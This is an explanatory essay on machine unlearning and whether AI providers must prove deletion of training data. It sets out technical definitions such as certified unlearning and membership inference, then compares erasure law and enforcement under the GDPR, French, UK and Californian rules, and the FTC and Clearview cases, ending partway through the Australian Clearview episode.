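# Verifiable machine unlearning: whether AI providers should have to prove that data was deleted

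## What deletion means once a model has learned from the data

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of particular training data from a machine learning model. Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to run "as if the data had never existed" after a deletion. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with exceptions, that organisations erase their personal data, and organisations now train models on such data. Verifiable machine unlearning also requires anyone who says that a model no longer carries the influence of some data to be able to show this to somebody else. Whether AI providers should have to do so is partly a legal question and partly a technical one, and both parts depend on what "deleted"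 means.

Suppose a woman named Marta discovers that a company used her photographs, along with millions of others, to train a face recognition model. The model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. During training, the company adjusted the model until pictures of the same person produced similar lists and pictures of different people produced dissimilar ones. To identify someone in a new picture, the company's system compares the resulting list with those stored in a database of people. When Marta asks for deletion, the company erases her image files and her database entry. But the model is a separate file made up of millions of numbers, called weights, and the deletion leaves that file unchanged.

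### How a photograph ends up in the weights

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm takes a few examples from the dataset, measures how wrong the model's output is, and moves each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with the next few examples, usually passing through the whole dataset several times. Marta's photographs slightly changed a great many weights, as did everyone else's, so no part of the finished file corresponds to her photographs the way a row in a table would.

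The company cannot record those nudges and subtract them later, because every update reflects all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the current training value. Training on 4 and then on 8 takes the weight to 2 and then to 5. Without the 4, it would have gone from 0 to 4. Subtracting the recorded first move from the final weight gives 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 4, because starting at 2 made the second move shorter. In a real model, thousands of steps may follow each photograph. The algorithm also draws its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights.

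Some simpler models avoid this difficulty. A basic spam filter may rely on counts, such as how many spam messages contain a given word, and its operator can remove a message by lowering the relevant counts by one. Cao and Yang's method uses totals of this kind. They removed a sample from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, in less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Neural networks have no such totals. For models that learn in repeated steps, Cao and Yang proposed resuming training from the old state without the sample, but Bourtoule and colleagues object that over the many steps a deep network needs, the result can diverge arbitrarily far from a properly retrained model.

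How much a single record matters varies a good deal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a measure, due to Feldman, of how far a model has memorised a record:

memorisation = Pr[model is right about the record, trained with it] − Pr[model is right about the record, trained without it]

The probabilities reflect the randomness of training. If 95 of 100 models trained with a blurred side view of Marta match it to her, but only 40 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.55. For a plain passport-style picture, both figures might be 95, giving a score of zero, because the model can learn enough from other people's pictures. Unusual records, such as mislabelled ones, tend to have high scores because a model could hardly get them right without memorising them. Memorisation also exposes a record to outsiders who try to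 detect or extract it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Marta's forget set may be harder to specify than it looks. If her friends' party pictures stay in the retain set, the model has still learned from her face, even if the company fully removes the influence of the pictures she listed. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish removing the influence of specific examples, which they would rename "untraining", from removing a whole concept that the examples illustrate. They consider deletion for privacy to be the first, narrower task.

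Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model so that the forget set has no influence on the result. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set. A provider can reduce the work by splitting the data among separate sub-models in advance. Because training is random, the formal definition requires the unlearning procedure to produce the same probability distribution over models as training on the retain set alone.

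Retraining a large model for every deletion request is usually too expensive. An alternative is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model so that it resembles one retrained without the data to be deleted, called the forget set. Some methods train the model further on the forget set, either with altered labels or to increase its error on that data. Others compute a correction to the model's weights.

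It is hard to say what counts as resemblance. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to show that having similar weights is not enough. In a linear model where each record governs its own weight, that weight would be exactly zero if the model had never trained on the record. An approximate method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 produces a model very close to the right one, but anyone who reads the weights can see that the record was in the training data.

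### Certified unlearning and the (ε, δ) limit

Guo and colleagues' answer borrows from differential privacy, a way of limiting mathematically what a computation reveals about any one person. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training set, F the forget set, D∖F the retain set and U the unlearning procedure. Then U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every D, every F and every set T of possible models,

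Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] + δ

Guo and colleagues stated this for the removal of one record, and later work, such as *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), states it for a set of records.

T can stand for any property an observer might check in the finished model, such as giving two particular photographs of Marta a similarity above 0.9. The first line means this property cannot be much more common among unlearned models than among models retrained without her pictures, and the second means it cannot be much rarer. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than e^ε, or about 1.105, times as likely under one procedure as under the other. If 2% of retrained models had the property, between roughly 1.81% and 2.21% of unlearned models would have it.

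δ allows for rare exceptions. With δ = 0.001, something that never happens after retraining could still happen one time in a thousand after unlearning. When ε and δ are both zero, this becomes the definition of exact unlearning.

The same two numbers, ε and δ, limit how well any test can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. An observer is given one model, equally likely to be either, and has to guess which it is. An inequality that *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) uses to limit such tests implies that the observer's two error rates must add up to at least (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, that minimum is 0.95, compared with 1 for blind guessing, so the observer is right at most 52.5% of the time. At ε = 3 the maximum rises to about 95%, so the word "certified" is not very informative unless ε and δ are also given.

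Guo and colleagues reached the guarantee for linear classifiers by computing a correction that removes most of a record's influence and adding random noise during the original training to hide what the correction misses. Extending this to the models now in use is hard. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all methods with such proofs for models that sort inputs into fixed categories or predict numbers, and that these methods do not carry over directly to generative AI. The proofs also rest on assumptions that training in practice may not meet.

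### Who can see what

A dispute about deletion involves three roles. The provider is the organisation that trained or runs the model and says it has deleted the data. It holds the training files, the code, the weights and any training records it kept. The data subject is the person the data is about, here Marta. She has her own photographs and, at best, a way to send pictures to the service and read the answers; she may not know which copies of her pictures the company used. The auditor checks the provider's statement and may be a regulator, an appointed third party or Marta herself. The auditor's access depends on what the provider grants or the law compels, and ranges from the service's answers to the weights and training records.

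The founding papers mostly assumed that providers could be trusted. Cao and Yang expected users to trust providers, who have strong incentives to comply, though they allowed for other arrangements. Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest provider but still required it to convince the user that the new model could have come from training without the user's data.

The most familiar tool for an outsider is membership inference, a statistical test for guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) observed that models often behave differently on training examples than on new ones, for instance by giving more confident answers. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target. Because they knew what data each shadow model had learned from, they could train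 another model to distinguish answers about training examples from answers about new ones. The method needs only queries to the target. Against classifiers that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, it reached median accuracies of 94% and 74%. Those were small models from a decade ago, but an auditor could use the same idea to test whether the face model responds to Marta's listed photographs as it does to training pictures or to new ones.

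Passing a membership test is a weaker result than certification. The (ε, δ) limit holds even against somebody who reads the model's weights, but *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) points out that researchers typically evaluate unlearning with membership tests that have no access to the weights.

### Three meanings of "deleted"

When the company writes to Marta that it has deleted her data, it may mean only that it has erased the files and the database entry. This helps, because nobody can now leak those copies or train another model on them. But a model that has already trained on the data keeps information from it, as Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*.

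The company may instead mean that the model no longer shows the data. The simplest way to do this is with an output filter, a rule that stops the system from showing certain content, such as Marta's name, without changing the weights. But to block Marta's face, the system must keep something that recognises it. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman, whom a filter can remove from a system's pictures only if it can identify him.

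A provider can also alter the weights until the unwanted output disappears, but this may leave more behind than it seems. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied twelve unlearning methods to image classifiers to remove one class, such as birds. They then restored a small set of bird-related internal features from the original model, in amplified form. For a method that assigns random labels to the forgotten images, this raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100%. Most of the methods could be reversed this way. Retraining without the bird pictures could be reversed too, with accuracy rising from 0% to above 95%, because the retraining had started from a network with general visual features learned from a much larger collection. Recovery therefore doesn't prove that the forget set still influences the model, but it does show that a model can fail completely at the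 output while its internal features remain usable.

Finally, the company may mean that the model is as it would be if it had never been trained on Marta's photographs. Exact and certified unlearning define this sense precisely, and it is the sense that matters for a deletion claim, a provider's statement that given data no longer influences a given model. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve "unlearning" for this sense and use other names for filters, refusals and similar measures. Much of the recent literature uses the term more loosely, so a provider can call a filter "unlearning" and still be consistent with that literature.

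None of the three statements implies another. The company could retrain without Marta's photographs and leave the files on a backup disk. It could also retrain correctly and still run a service that recognises her, because a model that has learned to compare faces in general can match two pictures of a person it never trained on. If the retrained model would match them, a correctly unlearned one should too. A model that has become unusually bad at recognising Marta's face alone does not resemble a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks for language models that reward wrong answers about the forget set, because a blanket refusal scores best on them even though it matches the retrained model worst. So if Marta tries the service with a new picture of herself, neither a match nor a failure to match can settle whether the company removed the influence of the old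 ones.

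## What the law requires and who must prove it

Marta cannot tell from using the service whether the company erased her data, so she depends on the law. It determines whether her right to erasure covers the trained model as well as the files, and who must prove that the erasure happened. EU law fairly clearly puts the burden of proof on the provider, but authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains anything to erase. California's legislature has written AI systems into its definition of personal information, but it requires much less proof from the provider.

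### The right to erasure in the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. For training data, the controller is usually the provider. The grounds are that:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them;
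- the person withdraws the consent on which the controller relied, and no other legal basis remains;
- the person objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue (for direct marketing, the objection alone is enough);
- the controller used the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them;
- the controller collected the data when offering an online service directly to a child.

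Which of these helps Marta depends on how the company got her photographs. If she uploaded them and agreed to training, she can withdraw her consent. Companies that scrape the web for training data often rely instead on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against those of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, discusses this basis in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). If the company relies on this basis, Marta could object, giving reasons from her own situation, and the company would have to stop unless it demonstrated compelling grounds to continue. Face recognition makes the company's position harder, because biometric data used to identify people belong to the GDPR's special categories, for which a legitimate interest is not enough. Without a further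 justification, the company used her photographs unlawfully, and she doesn't need to object.

Article 17 also has five exceptions. A controller may keep data as far as it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It may also keep them for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. A company selling face recognition would struggle to show that any of these exceptions covers its model.

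Article 17's list of exceptions does not include cost or technical difficulty. The article mentions cost only as a limit on how far a controller must go to tell other organisations about an erasure request for data it has made public. But the GDPR does not define erasure, and in 2018 the Austrian data protection authority accepted that a company could satisfy a request by anonymising the data instead of destroying them. The text of Article 17 therefore leaves open whether a provider must retrain its model or could instead adjust the weights or add an output filter.

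### Who carries the burden of proof

Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the basic principles of data protection, such as lawfulness and limits on storage, and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it does. Article 24 extends this duty to the rest of the regulation, including the right to erasure. The Court of Justice of the EU relied on both articles in a 2023 judgment about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency (case C-340/21). It held that the agency, not the people suing it, had to prove whether its security measures were appropriate. The same reasoning should apply to a dispute about erasure.

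Other articles put the burden of proof on the controller when it wants to refuse a request. If the company refuses because it cannot tell which data are Marta's, Articles 11 and 12 require it to demonstrate that it cannot identify her. Article 12 also requires it to demonstrate that her request is excessive if it refuses on that ground.

None of these articles specifies what a demonstration must contain. The company must tell Marta what it has done within a month, or within three months if the request is complex, but the GDPR does not give her a right to inspect the evidence behind the answer. If she doubts the answer, she can go to court or complain to her national authority, which can demand information, carry out audits and enter the company's premises. The authority can also order erasure, and fines for violating people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,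 whichever is higher.

In a French case, the face recognition company Clearview AI had to prove that it had deleted data. In October 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. Clearview had two months to comply and show the CNIL that it had done so. It sent no proof, and in April 2023 the CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million, without first having to establish that the pictures were still on Clearview's servers. Because Clearview sent nothing, the CNIL never had to decide how much proof would have been enough, let alone what would count as proof for a trained model.

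### Whether a model contains personal data

All of this applies to a model only if it contains personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not. These models break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens relate to one another. A person's name may be split across several tokens, and the authority argued that none of them refers to that person. It contrasted tokens with identifiers such as IP addresses, which can point to an individual and which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. It accepted that researchers had extracted training data from language models, but considered such attacks too laborious to count as a means anyone is reasonably likely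 to use.

If that is right, a person can demand erasure from the training files and can challenge the system's outputs, but has no rights over the model itself. The Hamburg authority drew this conclusion and added that unlawful training does not make the later use of a language model unlawful.

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It said that information from the training data can remain in a model's weights in mathematical form, and that someone may be able to extract it. A report that EDPB (2025) published on people's rights in AI systems describes machine learning models as behaving like lossy compressors of their training data. A JPEG file, which also uses lossy compression, does not store a picture dot by dot, but it still contains a picture because it holds enough numbers to rebuild an approximation.

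The comparison is limited because a JPEG file yields a version of its whole picture every time, while a language model reproduces some of its training records and may never reproduce most of them. This difference supports examining models one by one, as the EDPB does, but not a general rule that no language model contains personal data. Hamburg's judgement about effort is also dated. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, the UK regulator sees a growing number of reports that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords.

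Courts have considered a similar dispute in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them nearly word for word. That month the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, since it did not store them. Neither judgment interprets the GDPR. The facts differed too, because the Munich court had the reproduced lyrics as evidence.

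Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training set, so a model would not be anonymous if testers recovered the records of three people out of a million, a rate of only 0.0003%.

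A provider that calls its model anonymous must support that claim with evidence. The EDPB tells authorities to look at how the provider selected and cleaned the training data, whether its training methods limited memorisation, how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, and what documentation exists. If an authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the measures were effective, it may find that the provider has breached Article 5(2), even if nobody has extracted a record.

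This standard differs from the definition of unlearning. A model trained on Marta's photographs can still be anonymous in the EDPB's sense if nobody could realistically get information about her out of it. The GDPR would then no longer apply to the model, and she could not demand that the company retrain it. So a provider facing an erasure request can either argue that the model never contained the person's data in the legal sense or make a deletion claim. The EDPB has described in some detail the evidence it expects for anonymity, but it has no comparable list for a deletion claim.

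Opinion 28/2024 mentions unlearning among the extra measures that may help a provider justify relying on legitimate interests. The provider could let people report personal data that the model has memorised, along with a way to reproduce the problem, and then consider unlearning techniques. The data subject would therefore have to produce the first piece of evidence. This would be difficult for Marta, because a face recognition model does not output her photographs.

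The Opinion also covers models that were trained unlawfully. An authority may order the provider to erase the part of the dataset that was used unlawfully. If that is impossible, the authority may order the provider to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate.

The Hamburg authority cannot simply set the Opinion aside, because the EDPB can issue a binding decision when a national authority does not follow one of its opinions. But the Opinion doesn't declare any particular model to be personal data, so a provider can still argue that its model is not. The Hamburg paper would be little use to Marta's company anyway, because its argument about tokens concerns text, not models trained on faces.

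### What France accepts in place of retraining

The CNIL has given more practical advice than most authorities on what to do when a model contains personal data. Under its February 2025 guidance, a provider must first determine whether it can identify the person in the model. If it cannot, it may say so but must be able to demonstrate this, and the person may supply more information to help identify them. If a request is well-founded and the provider still has the training data, the CNIL's preferred remedy is to retrain the model. The provider may collect requests and retrain at intervals. It should also send the new version to organisations that use the old one.

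If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other measures, in particular output filters, as long as the provider shows that they are effective and robust. It prefers general rules that keep the system from producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist would itself contain personal data about the people who wanted to be forgotten. The CNIL also accepts that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request altogether.

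So a provider in France can meet a valid request with a filter, without changing the model's weights. It must then show that people cannot easily get around the filter, but it does not have to show that the model resembles one trained without the data.

The law on search engines provides a precedent for this. When someone invokes the right to be forgotten against Google, the usual remedy is for Google to stop showing certain links in searches for that person's name. The pages stay online, and other searches can still find them. The Court of Justice developed this approach in cases including *GC and Others* (2019). Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that the EDPB's draft guidelines apply that judgment to a different problem, the unintended collection of sensitive data through scraping. The guidelines would excuse such collection in some cases, if the collector resembles a search engine and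 prevents the data from spreading.

The comparison is less convincing for erasure, because a search engine links to a page that belongs to someone else, whereas a provider holds the model itself. A filter also protects Marta only as long as everyone uses the model through the provider's service. If someone steals the weights, or the provider publishes them, people can run the model without the filter.

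In their 2026 law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad are more demanding than the CNIL. They argue that approximate unlearning and output filters are often too imprecise to satisfy strict legal standards such as Article 17. They recommend that providers reserve filters for everyday safety and use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, partly because these methods leave a record that the provider can defend in an audit. Like the CNIL, though, they want remedies to be proportionate to the harm. They also treat unlearning as one partial remedy among several.

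The EU's AI Act leaves people's rights under the GDPR unchanged and adds no right to erasure of its own. *Position* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies possible uses for unlearning in complying with the Act, but finds that current methods fall short of what those uses would need.

### What the Irish and British regulators have obtained

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator in the EU. In September 2026 it published an account of its supervision of AI since 2021. By then it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services, including language models and face recognition, according to DPC's *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The DPC says it secured significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection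 of children, but it does not list erasure. In the full report, DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the chapter of observations on AI has a part on the right to object but none on the right to erasure.

This partly reflects the kind of work the report covers. The DPC's supervisors talk to companies before a product is launched, when there is still time to change what goes into the training set. Their latest results are similar. On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on people's private messages, and it reminded the public of the right to opt out of training. Neither measure helps someone whose data a company has already used. The DPC has paid some attention to erasure in general. In February the DPC (2026) welcomed a report on a European review of erasure practice that involved 32 authorities.

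The United Kingdom kept Articles 17 and 5(2) when it left the EU, so the legal starting point there is the same. On whether models contain personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is closer to the EDPB than to Hamburg. In its *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*, the regulator rejected the idea that a model can have no data protection implications of its own, because models may embed training data in a form that allows others to retrieve it. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Artificial intelligence*, the ICO also complained that developers often ignored requests from data subjects and too often had not built their systems to make answering them possible.

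In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). An eleventh, xAI, dropped out of the programme when the ICO opened a formal investigation into its chatbot Grok. The commitments include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards.

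The published examples mostly concern documentation. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of development. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Apple promised to add details to its documentation, including on its filters for excluding data. "Stronger ways to exercise rights" could include erasure, but no company in these examples promises to remove someone's data from a trained model or to prove that it has done so.

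The ICO does expect developers to show that they have safeguards that materially reduce risk, according to Poireault. That evidence would justify a system as a whole, but it would not show Marta whether the company had dealt with her photographs. The ICO also concedes that current ways of training large models make it technically hard to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government. The outcome could be better technology or a more lenient law, and the ICO has not said that it will require proof of deletion in the meantime.

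### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simplification but raised "key concerns", according to a news item listed on the EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page. The package had not become law by September 2026, when The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reported on the campaign against the EU's plans. In that article, the privacy activist Max Schrems warned that AI companies would be free to use everything people have ever entered into digital systems.

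The Commission's text leaves Articles 17 and 5(2) unchanged. A provider would still have to erase personal data on the same six grounds and be able to demonstrate compliance. But three amendments in the text could change what these duties mean for a model.

One proposed amendment would change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if somebody else could. A provider could use this to argue that its model contains no personal data as far as the provider is concerned. The test in Opinion 28/2024 is what anyone could reasonably get out of the model, so the amendment might make anonymity easier to claim.

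The proposal also confirms that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and in return it would give people an unconditional right to object. Marta would no longer have to give reasons, and the company could not refuse by citing compelling grounds of its own. But the Commission did not add this right to the grounds for erasure in Article 17, so if she objected after training, lawyers could dispute whether the company had to erase anything from the existing model or only leave her data out of the next one.

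The amendment closest to unlearning concerns sensitive data, such as information about health. A developer that finds such data in a training set or a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to protect the data from being disclosed or used to produce outputs. The GDPR itself would therefore allow something like an output filter as a fallback for sensitive data, much as the CNIL's guidance already does. The proposal does not specify how a developer would show that removal was too difficult or that its protection worked.

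### California's rule on AI systems

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, although the Federal Trade Commission has ordered some companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. Several states have created such a right. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the most relevant state law here because AB 1008, an amendment that took effect in January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in many formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

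California's test is therefore what a system can output, which avoids the dispute about what weights contain. But the wording does not exclude a chatbot with web search that outputs facts about Marta it has just found online and never learned in training. The wording also refers to systems, and an output filter is part of the system. A provider could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer "capable" of outputting her information, so there is nothing left to delete. The opposing argument is that the capability remains in the model and the filter only hides it. AB 1008 does not resolve this disagreement.

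The CCPA's deletion right is also narrower than Article 17 in a way that matters for training data. It covers only information that a business has collected *from* the consumer. Marta can ask the company to delete photographs she uploaded to its app, but if the company scraped them from a friend's page, it can reply that it did not collect them from her. The definition of personal information also excludes much of what people have lawfully made public, though it still covers biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. The right has eight further exceptions, including one for internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect.

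When the right does apply, California's regulations let the business permanently and completely erase the information from its existing systems, deidentify it, or aggregate it with other people's. A provider might argue that training is a form of aggregation because the weights combine information from millions of records, but that argument is weak if the model can still output facts about one person.

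The CCPA has no general counterpart to Article 5(2) on the burden of proof. A business must justify refusing a request as manifestly unfounded or excessive, explain other refusals, and keep records of requests and its responses for at least 24 months. Those records would show that the company received Marta's request, and when and how it replied, but they need not show what it did to the model. California's privacy agency can audit businesses, and data brokers face a separate audit duty, but Marta cannot sue over a failure to delete.

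### The regimes compared

Australia may soon join these jurisdictions. In August 2026, its government published a draft right to erasure that would cover large digital platforms, including AI platforms with more than 2.5 million average monthly users or more than A$500 million in annual revenue. Information Age's *Australians to gain 'right to erasure' under privacy reforms* (2026) describes a right to have platforms delete personal information but no specific rule for trained models, so the table omits Australia.

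| Regime | What it requires | Evidence it names | Technical proof that a model has forgotten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | Erasure on six grounds, including from a model that is not anonymous | For a claim of anonymity: training records, attack tests and other documentation. For a deletion claim: nothing specific, but the provider must be able to demonstrate compliance | No |
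| GDPR, as Hamburg read it in 2024 | Erasure from training files, and rights over outputs, but not over a language model itself | None for the model | No |
| CNIL guidance (France) | Retraining if proportionate, otherwise measures such as robust output filters | That the provider cannot identify the person, or that its filters work | No |
| Digital Omnibus (EU proposal) | Article 17 unchanged; removal of sensitive data found in a model, or protection against disclosure if removal is disproportionate | None specified | No |
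| United Kingdom | The same right as in the GDPR; the ICO expects developers to let people exercise it | That safeguards materially reduce risk | No |
| California (CCPA with AB 1008) | Deletion of information collected from the consumer, including in AI systems that can output it | Records of requests and responses, kept for 24 months | No |

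## The case for demanding evidence of deletion

EU law makes the provider responsible for demonstrating that it complied with an erasure request, but none of the regimes compared above requires technical proof that a model has forgotten anything. The argument for adding such a requirement has five premises:

1. A right to erasure implies a duty to carry out the erasure.
2. Outsiders cannot see a breach of that duty inside a model.
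3. Providers save money and keep accuracy by not complying.
4. The right is therefore empty unless somebody can check evidence of compliance.
5. A provider cannot produce such evidence afterwards unless it built its system to do so.

Premise 1 is legal and needs little defence wherever the right covers models. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, although the reasons outsiders cannot see a breach are technical. Premise 4 rests on the first three and on the assumption that nothing else, such as the fear of penalties, would make providers comply. Premise 5 is technical.

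Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) rely on both empirical premises in *Governing AI Forgetting*. They argue that users without privileged access cannot tell whether a provider has unlearned their data, and that unlearning makes models less accurate and therefore less profitable. They cite two face recognition companies, Everalbum and Clearview AI, as evidence that providers already ignore deletion requests. The official documents partly support this claim.

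### What Everalbum promised and what it kept

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. Users who closed their accounts had to click a button marked "DELETE" to confirm, and the company told customers who asked that this would permanently delete their photos and videos. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, about 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but Everalbum deleted none of their pictures until at least October 2019. These people had no way of noticing because they had lost access to their accounts.

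Meanwhile, the company was developing its own face recognition. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it compiled four training sets, combining millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets. It discarded the technology it developed with the first two sets. It submitted the technology from the third for government accuracy tests, and used the technology from the fourth in both the app and a service for businesses.

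Everalbum's scripts left photos from deactivated accounts out of each training set, so the FTC did not accuse the company of training on pictures of people who had already left. Photos from someone who left after the company compiled a set could still have influenced a model, but the FTC did not pursue that possibility. Lin and colleagues are right that Everalbum kept data it had promised to delete, but the data were stored files, so the case does not document a failure to unlearn. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

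The settlement nevertheless required Everalbum to delete models as well as data. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts. It had 90 days to delete the lists of numbers it had computed from people's faces without the users' express consent, along with every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

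Members of the Commission justified this by pointing to the value of the models. In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the agency had previously let violators keep algorithms that got much of their value from ill-gotten data. Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair, compared the remedy to making a company pay back money it had earned through deceptive marketing, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* (2021).

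Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement of compliance, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each of the three deletions. It also had to keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance and hand them over within ten days of a request. FTC staff could interview willing employees and pose as customers. The order did not provide for an independent expert to examine the company's servers or test its models.

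The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish Everalbum's compliance report, and the agency agreed in a letter, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021). By the time the report was due, the company had closed its Ever app and renamed itself Paravision. The report had one sentence about the deletions, in which Paravision stated that it had submitted, on time, written statements confirming them. Elsewhere in the report, the company wrote that it had not used data from the app to train the technology it now sold. Both claims may well be true, but a former Ever user who reads the report has only the company's word for them. The FTC has that word under oath and the right to ask for the records behind it.

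### Other orders to delete models

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought that Everalbum was the first company to agree to such a deletion in an FTC settlement. The FTC had, however, already included algorithms in a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Several more orders followed:

- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
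- In 2023, the FTC required the home camera company Ring, the education platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models or algorithms derived from data they had misused. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete theirs.
- In 2024, the antivirus company Avast had to delete algorithms derived from its customers' browsing histories.
- In January 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete products developed from people's past movements.

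These companies had to give up whole models or products. That is harsher than unlearning but simpler to describe, because the company does not need to show what the erased model's weights contained. It may still have to show that no later model descends from the old one, since engineers often start a new model from an existing model's weights or train it to imitate an existing model's answers. The Everalbum order's wording, "in whole or in part", is broad enough to cover such a model, but a sworn statement is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of how it built the new model.

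### Clearview AI and orders that nobody could check

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Unlike Everalbum, it had made no promise to the people in its database, most of whom had never dealt with it. It stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020, but according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, it refused to delete the pictures it already had.

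The federal commissioner had no power to order deletion, so the authorities of British Columbia, Alberta and Québec issued binding orders in December 2021. The orders covered the pictures and the numerical descriptions of faces computed from them. Alberta gave Clearview AI 50 days to report on its good-faith steps to comply, according to Mondaq's *Clearview AI ordered to comply with provincial regulators privacy recommendations*.

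Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), ordered Clearview in October 2021 to destroy everything it had collected from people in the country. The company had 90 days to do so and had to confirm the destruction in writing, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Clearview appealed, lost on the main points and dropped the case in August 2023, which left the order in force.

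In May 2024 a senator asked Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind whether Clearview had obeyed. Kind replied that this was "a technical matter" and hard to answer because the company was not in Australia. Internal papers that the OAIC later released show that its lawyers expected going to court to cost A$210,000 if Clearview did not contest the case and A$550,000 if it did. A contested case might take one or two years to reach judgment.

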